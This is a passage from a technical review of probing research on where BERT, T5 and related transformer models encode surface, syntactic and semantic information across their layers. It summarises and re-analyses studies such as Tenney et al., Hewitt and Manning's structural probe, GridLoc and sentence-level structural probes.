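| Sentence length | Surface | 93.9 | 3 | 96.2 | 69.5 |
| Which word from a fixed list occurs | Surface | 24.9 | 4 | 69.8 | 49.1 |
| Depth of the parse tree | Syntactic | 35.9 | 6 | 41.3 | 34.7 |
| Sequence of top-level constituents | Syntactic | 63.6 | 7 | 84.1 | 76.5 |
| Swap of two neighbouring words | Syntactic | 50.3 | 9 | 87.0 | 86.4 |
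| Tense of the main verb | Semantic | 82.2 | 9 | 90.0 | 89.5 |
| Singular or plural subject | Semantic | 77.6 | 6 | 88.1 | 84.0 |
| Singular or plural object | Semantic | 76.7 | 7 | 82.2 | 78.7 |
| Random replacement of a noun or verb | Semantic | 49.9 | 12 | 65.2 | 65.2 |
| Swap of two coordinated clauses | Semantic | 53.9 | 9 | 78.7 | 74.9 |

Jawahar and colleagues summarized these results as surface information at the bottom, syntactic information in the middle and semantic information at the top. The surface tasks peak at layers 3 and 4, but the syntactic tasks peak at layers 6, 7 and 9, and four of the five semantic tasks peak at those same layers. Only the replacement task peaks at the top. Many of the curves are also nearly flat. Accuracy on tense, for example, stays between 89.5% and 90.0% from layer 5 to layer 12, so its peak at layer 9 means little.

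The group names are part of the problem, since tense and the number of the subject are classed as semantic but are arguably grammatical properties. Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) concede this in a footnote to *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, their re-analysis. The replacement task is a better test of meaning because the new word may fit the grammar but not the sense.

Probing only the start token's vector also affects how accuracy changes across layers. At layer 0 this vector is the same for every sentence, so it can only gain information about a particular sentence through attention. Accuracy at identifying which word occurs in the sentence jumps from 24.9% at layer 1 to 65.0% at layer 2. Each word is already encoded in its own vector at layer 0, so the jump reflects how quickly information about the words reaches the start token.

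Jawahar and colleagues also ran every test on an untrained BERT with random weights. At layer 12, the untrained model beat the trained one by 21.4 points on sentence length. They suggested that training fills the upper layers with more complex information at the expense of such basic features. For some features, the layer with the highest accuracy is not the one where training helps most. On the number of the subject, the trained model is most accurate at layer 6, but its advantage over the untrained model is largest at layer 9.

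Another experiment varied the difficulty of a single task, in which a probe predicted whether a masked verb should be singular or plural from that verb's vector alone. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the noun "cabinet" could mislead the probe because it is singular while the subject, "keys", is plural. With no such noun between subject and verb, layer 8 did best, at 95.7%. Layer 8 was still best with one or two, at 75.7% and 58.7%. With three or four, layer 9 was best, at 50.3% and 48.9%, about what guessing would achieve. Jawahar and colleagues concluded that BERT needs deeper layers for long-distance dependencies. The best layer shifts by only one, although harder cases do gain more from depth. Between layers 4 and 8, accuracy rises by about 1 point without misleading nouns and by 23 points with one.

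Their test of phrases gave a different result for syntax. They built a vector for each of 3,000 short phrases from its first and last word, grouped the vectors into ten clusters without using labels, and measured how well the clusters matched the phrase types. The match was best at layer 1, scoring 0.38 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and fell to 0.16 by layer 8. Clustering mainly reflects the largest differences between vectors, but a trained probe can also detect weaker ones, so phrase types may still be recoverable from layers where the clusters match them poorly.

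### Which layers transfer best

The most detailed scores come from Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*. They trained linear probes on each layer for seventeen kinds of task and published every result. By "transferability" they meant how well a layer's vectors work for many tasks other than the one the model was trained on. The scores below are for BERT-large.

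| Task | Best layer, BERT-base | Best layer, BERT-large | Layer 0 | Best score | Layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 6 | 13 and 14 | 89.8 | 96.7 | 92.6 |
| Semantic tags | 6 | 13 | 82.3 | 93.8 | 88.3 |
| Short phrases | 7 | 14 | 70.4 | 93.6 | 83.3 |
| Parent constituent | 7 | 15 | 84.3 | 96.1 | 91.8 |
| Great-grandparent constituent | 8 | 16 | 46.2 | 67.9 | 58.0 |
| Dependency labels | 8 | 16 | 83.6 | 96.2 | 91.1 |
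| Entities | 9 | 17 | 54.0 | 84.4 | 74.8 |
| Whether an event happened | 9 and 11 | 19 | 52.8 | 76.3 | 72.7 |
| Coreference | 11 | 21 | 73.8 | 81.1 | 79.4 |

No single layer was best for every task, but most tasks peaked somewhat above the middle of the stack. In the LSTM versions of ELMo, the first layer was the best or close to it on most tasks. The peaks in BERT-base and BERT-large fell at similar relative depths, which supports Tenney and colleagues' stretching effect with a different measure. The order matched theirs at both ends, with parts of speech peaking early and coreference late. In both models, higher constituents peaked one layer later than lower ones, much as Blevins and colleagues had found in recurrent networks.

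Semantic tags peak together with parts of speech, probably because both label single words and often need little context. This does not fit a division into shallow syntax and deep meaning. Short phrases peak at layer 7 of BERT-base here, whereas Jawahar and colleagues' clusters matched phrase types best at layer 1.

Probing accuracy for entities peaks at layer 17 of BERT-large, far above the expected layer of 4.64 that Tenney and colleagues reported for entity types. Part of the gap comes from the two studies' different rules for assigning a task to a layer. The tasks also differ, because Tenney and colleagues gave their probe the span of the name and had it classify only the type, while Liu and colleagues' probe received one word at a time and had to detect whether it belonged to a name.

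Part-of-speech accuracy in BERT-base varies by only about 0.4 points between layers 4 and 10, so the exact peak matters little. The evidence for coreference in BERT-base is also weak. The probe had to decide whether two mentions referred to the same thing, and its accuracy rose from 74.9% at layer 0 to 76.9% at layer 11, compared with 73.0% for static word vectors alone. The evidence from BERT-large is better, because accuracy stayed near 75% up to layer 16 and then rose to 80.5% by layer 19.

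At the top of BERT-large, scores fall on every task in the table. A probe for parts of speech does no better at layer 24 than at layer 1. Liu and colleagues proposed a trade-off, in which layers close to the output specialise in the training task and become less useful for others. To test this, they trained new word predictors on each layer of the ELMo models. Word prediction improved steadily with depth in the LSTMs, while in ELMo's transformer version the top layer was best but the middle layers showed no steady trend. Across all the models tested, layers that were better for predicting words were worse for the probing tasks. Liu and colleagues left BERT out of this test because its training code was not public, so the trade-off remained an inference for BERT.

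### Parse trees as distances

The probes described so far predict one label at a time. Hewitt and Manning (*A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, 2019) asked whether a layer's vectors contain the shape of the whole parse tree. In a dependency tree, the distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. In "Marie Curie said she was born in Warsaw", "she" is one link from "born" and two from "said".

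The structural probe learns a single matrix $B$ for a layer and uses it to transform all the word vectors. The squared distance between two transformed vectors should then equal the distance in the tree, $d_T$:

$$\lVert B(h_i - h_j) \rVert^2 \approx d_T(w_i, w_j)$$

Training minimises the average gap between the two sides over all pairs of words in each sentence:

$$\min_B \sum_{s} \frac{1}{|s|^2} \sum_{i,j} \left| \, d_T(w_i, w_j) - \lVert B(h_i - h_j) \rVert^2 \, \right|$$

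where $|s|$ is the number of words in sentence $s$. The same matrix has to work for every sentence, so it cannot store the trees themselves.

Squared distances can reproduce trees that ordinary distances, in most cases, cannot. In the example, "she", "was" and "said" are each one link from "born" and two links from one another. With ordinary distances, "born" would have to lie halfway between "she" and "was", and also halfway between "she" and "said". That would put "was" and "said" at the same point, although they should be two apart. With squared distances, each link can be a step of length 1 at right angles to all the others. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance between two words then equals the number of links between them. *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (2019) offers this construction as an explanation of why squared distances suit tree structure.

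Hewitt and Manning turned the predicted distances into a tree by linking all the words of a sentence so that the total distance was as small as possible. They counted how many links matched the annotated tree, ignoring direction, and computed the rank correlation between predicted and true distances.

| Vectors | Correct links | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None: each word linked to the next | 48.9% | 0.58 |
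| Untrained recurrent network on ELMo's word embeddings | 59.8% | 0.73 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% | 0.83 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% | 0.85 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% | 0.86 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7% | 0.87 |

The same kind of probe recovers nearly 60% of the links from the untrained network, which mixes context into the word vectors at random. Training accounts for the further 20 or so points in BERT. The best layers, 7 of 12 and 15 or 16 of 24, are close to those where Liu and colleagues found dependency labels easiest to predict. Dependency structure was therefore easiest to recover slightly above the middle of BERT with two quite different probes. Hewitt and Manning also found that accuracy stopped improving once $B$ had between 64 and 128 dimensions, so the tree takes up a small part of the vector space.

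A second version of the probe uses the squared length of each word's transformed vector to predict how far the word is from the root of the tree. In BERT-large it identified the root, usually the main verb, in 89.4% of sentences at layer 15 and 90.1% at layer 16. Together the two versions recover most of the tree's structure, but not the type of each link, such as subject or object.

Jawahar and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They tried to rebuild BERT's vector for a sentence from the sentence's word embeddings and a code for each word's position. Some codes gave the word's position in the sequence, and one gave its position in the parse tree. From layer 5 upwards, the parse-tree code gave the closest reconstruction. At layer 10, its error was 0.036, compared with 0.043 for left-to-right positions and 0.049 for positions in random trees.

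A model may not be better at grammar even if syntax trees can be recovered from its vectors. *Does BERT agree?* (2019), which tests BERT's word predictions rather than its vectors, cites both Hewitt and Manning's result and work by van Schijndel and colleagues, who found that BERT did not consistently outperform LSTM language models on English subject-verb agreement.

### How far the authors' conclusions went

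Tenney and colleagues concluded that language models can represent the kinds of syntactic and semantic abstraction that linguists traditionally thought necessary for processing language. The pipeline in their title is an average over sentences, and they wrote that the model "can and often does adjust this pipeline dynamically". They did not argue that BERT finishes one stage before starting the next.

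Jawahar and colleagues made the broader claim that BERT's layers form a hierarchy from surface features to semantic ones. They left open whether this hierarchy would hold for noisy text or for languages with freer word order than English.

Liu and colleagues were more doubtful that the upper layers expressly encode high-level semantics, as earlier work had suggested they might. They thought it more likely that some semantic phenomena appear in high layers because they happen to help with predicting words. On this view, coreference would peak late because knowing what "she" refers to helps to predict a missing word, even if no layer is devoted to meaning as such.

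None of the four studies tested whether BERT uses the information. Their evidence also depends on which labels the researchers chose to probe for. Li (2022), in *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models*, later looked for an order without such labels by modelling the normal range of vectors at each layer and measuring how unusual the vectors became when a sentence contained an anomaly. In RoBERTa, violations of grammar generally produced unusual vectors at earlier layers than violations of meaning did, and violations of common sense did not produce them at any layer.

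That result supports a coarse order from grammar to meaning. The finer order that Tenney and colleagues reported is less certain. Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021) reproduced the earlier findings in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, but attributed much of the difference between tasks to the length of text each example spans.

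## Does BERT's order survive re-analysis?

Tenney and colleagues wrote that BERT represents the steps of the traditional pipeline "in an interpretable and localizable way", and Jawahar and colleagues placed surface, syntactic and semantic information in the bottom, middle and top layers. Neither group tested statistically how well its scores fitted the order it described. Other researchers did so between 2020 and 2022, and also tried new test sets, other languages and sentences made of nonsense words. They mostly accepted the original scores but disputed what they show about depth.

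### Rank correlations in the sentence-level tests

Niu and colleagues began with Jawahar and colleagues' ten tasks. They numbered the stages of the pipeline (1 for surface tasks, 2 for syntactic, 3 for semantic) and asked whether tasks from later stages peak at higher layers. Their measure, Kendall's τ, looks at every pair of tasks. A pair agrees with the pipeline if the task from the later stage also has the higher peak, and disagrees if it has the lower one. With $C$ agreeing pairs and $D$ disagreeing pairs,

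$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{(N - T_{\text{stage}})(N - T_{\text{layer}})}}$$

where $N$ is the number of pairs, $T_{\text{stage}}$ the number of pairs from the same stage and $T_{\text{layer}}$ the number that peak at the same layer. A value near 1 means that the two orders match, and a value near 0 that they are unrelated.

Ten tasks make 45 pairs, of which 24 agree with the pipeline's order and 3 disagree. Fourteen pairs share a stage and five share a peak layer, so τ is 21 / √(31 × 40), or 0.596. But 16 of the 24 agreements involve one of the two surface tasks, which peak below all the others. The other eight tasks make 15 pairs of a syntactic task and a semantic one. The semantic task peaks higher in eight of these pairs, lower in three and at the same layer in four. The τ for these eight tasks is 0.269, which could easily arise by chance with so few tasks.

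A second version of the test assigned each task a different layer to maximize the product of all ten accuracies. Because many of the accuracy curves are nearly flat, tasks could move a long way with little loss of accuracy. The tense task, for example, moved from layer 9 to layer 5. The correlation fell to 0.455 with the surface tasks included and 0.049 without them.

Jawahar and colleagues' claim can reasonably be defended by arguing that tense, subject number and object number are mislabelled as semantic. If those three tasks move to the syntactic group, no task in that group peaks above layer 9, and the two remaining semantic tasks peak at layers 9 and 12. The same formula then gives 0.60 for syntax against semantics. Two semantic tasks are too few to establish an order, but the low correlation is no stronger evidence against one.

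### Depth or spread?

Niu and colleagues arranged Tenney and colleagues' eight tasks in pipeline order, from parts of speech to relations. They then used Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, to compare the tasks' positions with several measures taken from BERT-large.

| Measure for each task | Correlation with pipeline order |
|---|---|
| Expected layer | 0.933 |
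| Centre of gravity | 0.319 |
| How far the gains depart from an even spread over the layers | −0.869 |
| How strongly the gains shrink with depth, by rank | −0.793 |

The first row strongly supports the pipeline, but the second barely supports it. Niu and colleagues objected to the first row on two grounds.

One problem with the expected layer is that layer numbers are ordinal. They give the order of the layers but no meaningful distance between them. The expected layer nevertheless multiplies each gain by its layer number, so a one-point gain at layer 20 adds as much to the numerator as a 20-point gain at layer 1. Niu and colleagues called the result a "layer torque". As an alternative, they ranked the 24 gains for each task by size and computed how closely this ranking followed the order of the layers. Tasks that depend on deep layers should score low. Parts of speech scored highest, at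 0.659, and relations lowest, at 0.261. Coreference scored 0.428, slightly above constituents at 0.413, so by this measure it is no deeper than phrase structure.

The other objection is that a task's expected layer depends on how widely its gains are spread. If a task gained equally from each of the 24 layers, its expected layer would be 12.5, even though no region of the network specialised in it. A task whose gains come mostly from the first few layers has a low expected layer. The three tasks with the highest expected layers (coreference, relations and proto-roles) are also those that Niu and colleagues considered impossible to localise. The spread of the gains tracks the pipeline order almost as well as the expected layer does. For every task, the largest gain came within the first four layers, and for six of the eight it came at layer 1. Niu and colleagues concluded that the data are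 equally consistent with surface, syntactic and semantic information running in parallel through the whole stack, with semantic information spread the most evenly.

These objections weaken the claim about regions more than the claim about order. The ranking that avoids layer numbers still correlates with the pipeline at −0.793, and eight tasks are too few to tell whether −0.869 is a better fit than −0.793 or a worse one than 0.933. Treating layers as equal steps also has some justification, since each layer performs the same kind of computation once. The weak correlation for centre of gravity comes largely from relations and proto-roles, whose mixing weights were close to uniform. For the six tasks of the traditional pipeline alone, Tenney and colleagues' figures give a correlation of 0.87, though most of that comes from parts of speech and coreference at the two ends.

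Coreference is therefore the strongest example of a semantic task that relies on late layers. Its gains are spread across layers, but a probe with access to all of them still uses the upper half more than it would if it weighted every layer equally. Probes for relations and proto-roles do not lean toward the upper half in this way.

### GridLoc: which token, as well as which layer

Tenney and colleagues used the same mixing weights for every sentence, so the weights cannot show whether a probe needs different layers for different sentences. Niu and colleagues built a probe called GridLoc that computes new weights over both layers and tokens for each sentence.

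It works in two steps. At each layer $\ell$, a small recurrent network reads the vectors of the whole sentence and gives every token $t$ a weight. The weighted sum is a single vector for that layer:

$$a^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{softmax}\left(w_{\text{token}} \cdot \mathrm{RNN}(H^{(\ell)})\right), \qquad \hat{h}^{(\ell)} = \sum_t a_t^{(\ell)} h_t^{(\ell)}$$

A second set of weights then combines the layers, and a classifier predicts the label from the result:

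$$b = \mathrm{softmax}\left(w_{\text{layer}} \cdot \hat{H}\right), \qquad \tilde{h} = \sum_\ell b_\ell\, \hat{h}^{(\ell)}$$

The weights $a$ show which words the probe relied on, and the weights $b$ show which layers it relied on. Niu and colleagues trained GridLoc on the same ten tasks with BERT-base. They used 20 random seeds and recorded the weights after each of 30 passes through the training data, which gave 600 results per task. The correlation between the most heavily weighted layer and the pipeline stage was 0.503 across all ten tasks and 0.134 without the surface tasks.

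The layer weights were also unstable. When the probe had to detect two swapped words, the preferred layer varied across sentences with a standard deviation of 2.16 layers under one random seed and 0.78 under another. For tense, the standard deviation was 2.36 layers. The choice of token was much steadier. On the tense task, GridLoc gave most weight to the verb, or to the word piece carrying its ending, at nearly every layer. On the task with swapped clauses, it gave most weight to the conjunction.

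The exception was predicting the depth of the parse tree, where the probe relied on different words at different layers. On average, prepositions got their highest weight at layer 3.19, verbs at 5.03, pronouns at 6.68, punctuation at 7.18 and nouns at 7.33. The training labels for this task contain no parts of speech, so the probe cannot have learned the distinction from them directly. Niu and colleagues pointed out that nouns and prepositions belong to the same level of the pipeline but occupy different layers here.

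GridLoc's evidence has its own weaknesses. It relies on attention weights, and researchers disagree about whether these explain a classifier's decisions. The 30 results from each seed come from a single training run. In at least one run the weights did not settle until about the fifteenth pass, so many of the 600 results describe half-trained probes. The low correlation also depends on the disputed task labels. Variation between sentences does not contradict Tenney and colleagues, who claimed only an average order and gave examples that departed from it.

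The finding about word classes has some independent support. De Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020), in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, trained part-of-speech probes on every layer of a Dutch BERT and of multilingual BERT. They examined the 1,720 test words (15%) that at least one of the 26 probes tagged incorrectly. Accuracy on closed classes such as pronouns and determiners rose for about six layers and then stayed level. Nouns reached their best scores early, verbs kept improving for longer, and adjectives and adverbs became harder to identify in the later layers. These models therefore don't encode all parts of speech at the same depth. The two studies differ on which classes come first, since GridLoc relied on verbs at lower layers than nouns. GridLoc measured which words help to predict tree depth, while De Vries and colleagues measured tagging accuracy, so neither study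 gives a general ranking of word classes.

### Context length

Some tasks have longer examples than others. To label "Marie Curie" as a person, a probe needs only two words, but a pronoun may be a whole paragraph away from its antecedent. Slobodkin and colleagues asked how much of the order comes from this difference. They defined context length as the distance from the start of the earliest marked span to the end of the latest, and trained probes on BERT-base for all of Tenney and colleagues' tasks except part-of-speech tagging. They computed the expected layer separately for examples of different lengths. The expected layer rose with length for coreference, semantic roles, dependencies and relations.

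An invented example shows how averaging over lengths can mislead. Suppose the expected layer is 3 for short dependencies and 6 for long ones, while for entity names it is 4 for short ones and 7 for long ones. Dependencies have the lower expected layer at both lengths. But if 80% of the dependencies are long and 80% of the entity names are short, the averages are 5.4 for dependencies and 4.6 for entity names, which reverses the order.

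Slobodkin and colleagues found exactly this pair in BERT. Dependencies had a lower expected layer than entities in every range of lengths, but came out higher when all the dependencies spanned nine or more tokens and all the entities three to five. To correct for length, they used a quantity from causal analysis, the natural direct effect. It compares tasks $t_1$ and $t_2$ as if both had the context lengths $c$ of $t_1$:

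$$\mathrm{NDE}_{t_1 \to t_2} = \sum_c \left[\bar{E}_\Delta(c, t_2) - \bar{E}_\Delta(c, t_1)\right] P(c \mid t_1)$$

In the invented case, with dependencies as $t_1$ and entities as $t_2$, this gives +1, whereas the raw averages gave −0.8. On the real data, the correction made the gap between one pair of tasks more than 50 times larger (a change of 1.24 layers) and shrank another by 86% (0.73 of a layer). It reversed the order of some pairs.

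Slobodkin and colleagues could produce 196 different rankings of the seven tasks by choosing the mix of context lengths separately for each task. They concluded that Tenney and colleagues' results do not necessarily show a pipeline. This is less damaging than it may seem, because 196 is only about 4% of the 5,040 possible rankings, and some of the 196 require extreme mixes that no ordinary corpus would contain.

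In two cases, controlling for length brings BERT closer to the pipeline. At equal lengths, dependencies come before entities in BERT-base, as in Tenney and colleagues' abstract but not in their figures for BERT-large. Constituents also have a lower expected layer than semantic roles in every range of lengths. Still, the study rules out treating a difference between two expected layers as a difference between kinds of knowledge when the examples also differ in length. Coreference's depth might result from distance alone, even if distance is part of what makes the task harder and more semantic.

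### Where information first appears

A traditional pipeline adds each kind of information at a particular step and then passes it on. On this view, the layer that adds the most matters more than the layer with the highest total, and Kunz and Kuhlmann built their measures around that idea. Starting from $G_\ell$, the accuracy a probe gains when it sees layer $\ell$ as well as the one below, they computed each layer's share of all the positive gains:

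$$\mathrm{EMI}_\ell = \frac{\max(0, G_\ell)}{\sum_{k=1}^{L} \max(0, G_k)}$$

They called this emergent information and applied it to seven BERT models, each trained on one language (Czech, English, Finnish, German, Hebrew, Swedish or Turkish). They compared usual and unusual parts of speech, and also used probes to predict the positions of a word's parent and grandparent in the dependency tree. In "Marie Curie said she was born in Warsaw", the parent of "she" is "born" and the grandparent is "said". The table gives the average percentage of the gains that came in the lowest layers.

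| Task | Layer 1 | Layers 1–2 | Layers 1–3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word in its most frequent part of speech | 23.5 | 54.0 | 75.7 |
| Word in another part of speech | 35.4 | 61.8 | 76.5 |
| Position of parent | 19.8 | 47.3 | 67.1 |
| Position of grandparent | 15.7 | 40.3 | 61.5 |

Accuracy on parents and grandparents peaks near the middle of these 12-layer models, at layers 6.1 and 6.7 on average, but more than 60% of the gains come from the first three layers. Kunz and Kuhlmann concluded that the features contributing most to these tasks are surprisingly shallow.

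Only one of the two expected orders held. Grandparents depended less on the lowest layers than parents did in 15 of 21 comparisons across the seven models. But unusual parts of speech, which should need more context and therefore more depth, gained earlier than usual ones.

The models also differed widely. The first three layers supplied 79% of the gains for parents in the Czech model but 27% in the Hebrew one. Accuracy on unusual parts of speech peaked at layer 4 in the Finnish model and at layer 11 in the German one. Kunz and Kuhlmann did not attribute these differences to the languages, because the models also differ in their training text and other details.

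A large gain at layer 1 is not very surprising, because layer 1 is the first to add context, and later layers still improve on it. Kunz and Kuhlmann acknowledge that the measure may misjudge where information arises if that information fades and then returns, which can happen because the residual stream lets it skip layers. Their tests cover only syntax, so they don't show whether meaning comes later.

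De Vries and colleagues used the older kind of measure, mixing weights, and found more stable results. In both the Dutch and the multilingual model, the weights for parts of speech, dependencies, entities and coreference followed roughly the same order as in English BERT. The curves for parts of speech and dependencies looked much the same on two Dutch treebanks from different genres. But the multilingual model's weights always peaked at an earlier layer than the Dutch model's, so only the rough order carries over from English.

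### Grammar without meaning

Even if syntax is easiest to recover from the middle layers, a probe for syntax might succeed there partly by using word meaning. Given the words "dog", "chased" and "cat", a reader can guess which word attaches to which without knowing their order. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, tested this with grammatical but meaningless sentences like those in Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky".

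"Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?" took 1,398 test sentences from an English treebank and replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with invented words wherever one was available in the right grammatical form. Function words, endings and parse trees stayed the same, so a probe that read only syntax should have done equally well on both versions. The paper trained two probes on ordinary sentences, using the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. Hewitt and Manning's structural probe predicts the distance between words in the tree. The perceptron probe learns distances that yield the correct tree when the closest words are linked.

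All three models did worse on the nonsense sentences with both probes. With the perceptron probe, the share of correct links fell by an average of 15.4 percentage points, though BERT still beat static word vectors combined with word positions by 20.4 points. Results were less favourable with the structural probe, which Hall Maudslay and Cotterell compared with a baseline that ignores the words and predicts the most common tree for a sentence of that length. BERT's lead over this baseline, measured as a rank correlation between predicted and true distances, shrank by 53%, from 0.078 to 0.037. RoBERTa's shrank by 77%. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly worse than the 0.584 that comes from linking each word to the next.

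The baselines do well because the task is simpler than full parsing. The probes don't predict the direction or type of each link, which leaves only 125 possible trees for a five-word sentence. With directions and 36 link types, there would be more than a billion.

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell did not conclude that BERT lacks syntax. The probes were trained only on ordinary sentences, and may have learned to rely on meaning because it was available. A fairer test would also train them on nonsense, but there weren't enough invented words for that. The language models had also been trained on real text, so invented words may disturb their vectors for reasons unrelated to grammar. BERT's remaining 20-point lead suggests that much of what the perceptron probe finds does not depend on familiar content words.

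The experiment used only each model's best layer, so it does not show whether syntax would still peak in the middle layers if probes could not use meaning. It does show that a curve labelled "syntax" in earlier studies may partly measure semantics, which is a problem for any attempt to assign some layers to syntax and others to semantics.

### How much of the order is left

The finding that BERT encodes surface information in its low layers held up best. Niu and colleagues assigned layers in two ways, and both placed sentence length and the presence of a particular word in low layers. GridLoc also drew on low layers for both properties. This result comes from only two tasks on one model, but none of the re-analyses contradicts it.

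The case for syntax in the middle layers rests on many more studies. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 articles on syntax in transformer language models, published up to July 2025, but excludes encoder-decoder models such as T5. Among the 56 studies that report where syntactic information is located, the middle layers are the most commonly reported location. Graichen and colleagues interpret this as syntax being encoded more strongly there but also present in other layers, and they note that studies draw the boundary between "middle" and "upper" differently.

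The field has concentrated on a few models and one language, so the 56 studies are not all independent confirmations. BERT alone accounts for 30% of the results in the review's database, and BERT and its variants together account for 58%. English is the only language tested in 69% of the articles, and 91% include it. Only 13% of the articles compare models that read in both directions with models that read left to right. Of the probing studies, 85% report recovering syntactic information, but Graichen and colleagues suspect that publication bias may have raised this figure.

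The evidence for a sharp boundary between syntactic and semantic layers is much weaker. The two groups of sentence-level tasks overlap, the gains for the most semantic tasks are spread across most of the layers, and syntactic probes use information about meaning. Graichen and colleagues favour a view in which representations change gradually through overlapping stages.

The broader idea that syntax comes before meaning has nevertheless remained popular. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, call it the "emergent consensus" and report that their geometric methods partly confirm it. Gerald Penn, who co-wrote the 2022 critique, has since co-written a paper supporting the idea. In *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets*, Liu, Srinivasan and Penn (2026) compared the directions and lengths of the vectors within a text instead of using probes. They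 call a token a repelling magnet if vectors that point in a similar direction to its own tend to be short, and an attracting magnet if they tend to be long. They measure a magnet's strength by fitting a straight line that predicts every token's vector length from its similarity to the candidate, and taking the share of variance explained.

In BERT and four decoder-only models, the repelling magnets in the early layers were mostly function words such as "the" and "was". In these layers, the correlation between a token's magnet strength and whether it was a function or a content word reached 0.8, and it declined with depth. In versions of BERT fine-tuned on particular tasks, erasing the early repelling magnets cut part-of-speech accuracy from 91% to below 10% but had little effect on semantic tasks. Erasing late attracting magnets mainly hurt semantic tasks.

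This avoids the objection that the probe itself has learned the task, and it suggests that the early layers treat grammatical words differently from others. But function words are also the most frequent words in English, so the correlation alone cannot show whether the difference is due to grammar or frequency. The evidence on meaning comes from two tasks, sentiment and question answering. Neither requires the finer distinctions, such as entity types and semantic roles, that the 2019 pipeline placed in sequence.

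## Where do T5 and other encoder-decoder models hold this information?

There is far less direct evidence on encoder-decoder models than on BERT. Of the 25 models Li and Subramani tested, only a multilingual version of T5 has both an encoder and a decoder. Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *Investigating semantic subspaces of Transformer sentence embeddings through linear structural probing*, say that models such as T5 are understudied, largely because the standard method of probing one token's vector at a time is harder to apply outside the BERT family.

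### The encoder is half of the model

BERT predicts masked words from the output of its last layer, whereas T5's encoder passes its final vectors to a decoder, whose own layers then predict the words. T5-large has 24 layers in each stack, so the top of its encoder is halfway through the model's 48 layers and might resemble BERT's middle layers more than its top ones.

Results from translation systems fit this idea. When Limisiewicz and Mareček compared how well different layers reflect syntax trees, the middle layers did best in BERT, multilingual BERT and GPT-2, but the top layers did best in the encoders of transformer translation systems. They point out that an encoder is only the first half of a translation system, so its top layers are in the middle of the full model.

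The translation results are weaker than they sound. Raganato and Tiedemann got them from attention weights, not from probes on the encoder's vectors. They treated the weights between words as possible links and built the tree with the strongest links. In the survey's figures, the best layer got between 17.5% and 24.0% of the links right, depending on the target language. Joining the words in a simple chain gets 35%. Voita and colleagues looked for attention heads that track particular dependencies, such as between a verb and its subject, and found them in every encoder layer except the first.

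The decoder starts from the embeddings of the output tokens rather than continuing from the encoder's output, and each of its layers attends directly to the encoder's final vectors. An input token's vector doesn't change after the encoder's last layer. Relative depth in an encoder-decoder model can therefore mean depth within one stack or within the whole model. If both stacks have the same number of layers, the top of the encoder is at 100% depth within the encoder and 50% within the whole model.

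### Sentence meaning in T5's encoder

Nikolaev and Padó adapted the structural probe from words to sentences. For each layer they learned a matrix $M$ that transforms sentence vectors so that the distance between two of them matches the difference in meaning between the sentences:

$$\min_M \sum_{(i,j)} \left( \lVert M r_i - M r_j \rVert - d_{ij} \right)^2$$

Here $r_i$ and $r_j$ are the vectors of two sentences. The target $d_{ij}$ comes from human ratings of the pair's similarity from 0 to 5, converted to a difference between 0 and 1. Nikolaev and Padó trained the probe on 5,749 pairs and measured the rank correlation between distances and ratings on another 1,379. The number of rows in $M$ sets the size of the subspace the probe can use. Nikolaev and Padó tried 2 to 512 dimensions and the full width of each model's vectors.

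Nikolaev and Padó averaged the token vectors to get a sentence vector for BERT, its relatives RoBERTa and ELECTRA, and T5's encoder. For the decoder-only models GPT-2, Llama and OPT, they used the vector of the last token, which is the only token that can attend to the whole sentence. They left out T5's decoder because they expected the encoder to be mainly responsible for representing the input.

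The table gives the best correlation for any subspace size, at the reported layer closest to each relative depth.

| Model | 25% | 50% | 75% | 92% | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| ELECTRA-large | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| T5-large, encoder | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.74 |
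| GPT-2 large | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| Llama 7B | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| OPT 30B | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.56 |

T5's correlation declines through most of the encoder, stays about the same from layer 22 to layer 23, and then doubles at layer 24. The T5-efficient models, a later series, also do best at the last layer at every size from "mini" to "XXL". T5 also needs a larger subspace than the other models. At layer 24, its correlation is 0.45 with 64 dimensions and 0.74 with 128, whereas the decoder-only models do best with 8 to 32.

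The jump at T5's last encoder layer may have a technical cause. This is at least as plausible as the layer assembling the meaning of the sentence, which one layer is unlikely to do. T5, GPT-2, Llama and OPT rescale the residual stream once more after their last layer. The software library that Nikolaev and Padó used returns the last layer's vectors after this step but the other layers' vectors before it. BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA normalize within every layer instead. In the table, results jump at the last layer for all four models with the extra step but for none of the other three. Rescaling the earlier layers' vectors in the same way before training the probe would show how much of the jump remains.

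Other evidence also suggests that the low scores partly reflect how the probe was trained. At layer 44 of OPT 30B, distances between the original vectors, before any matrix is applied, have a correlation of 0.49 with the ratings. The best learned matrix reaches only 0.38, although a full-size matrix could have matched 0.49 by leaving the vectors unchanged. Nikolaev and Padó describe their scores as lower bounds, and the scores in the dip before T5's last layer are best read that way.

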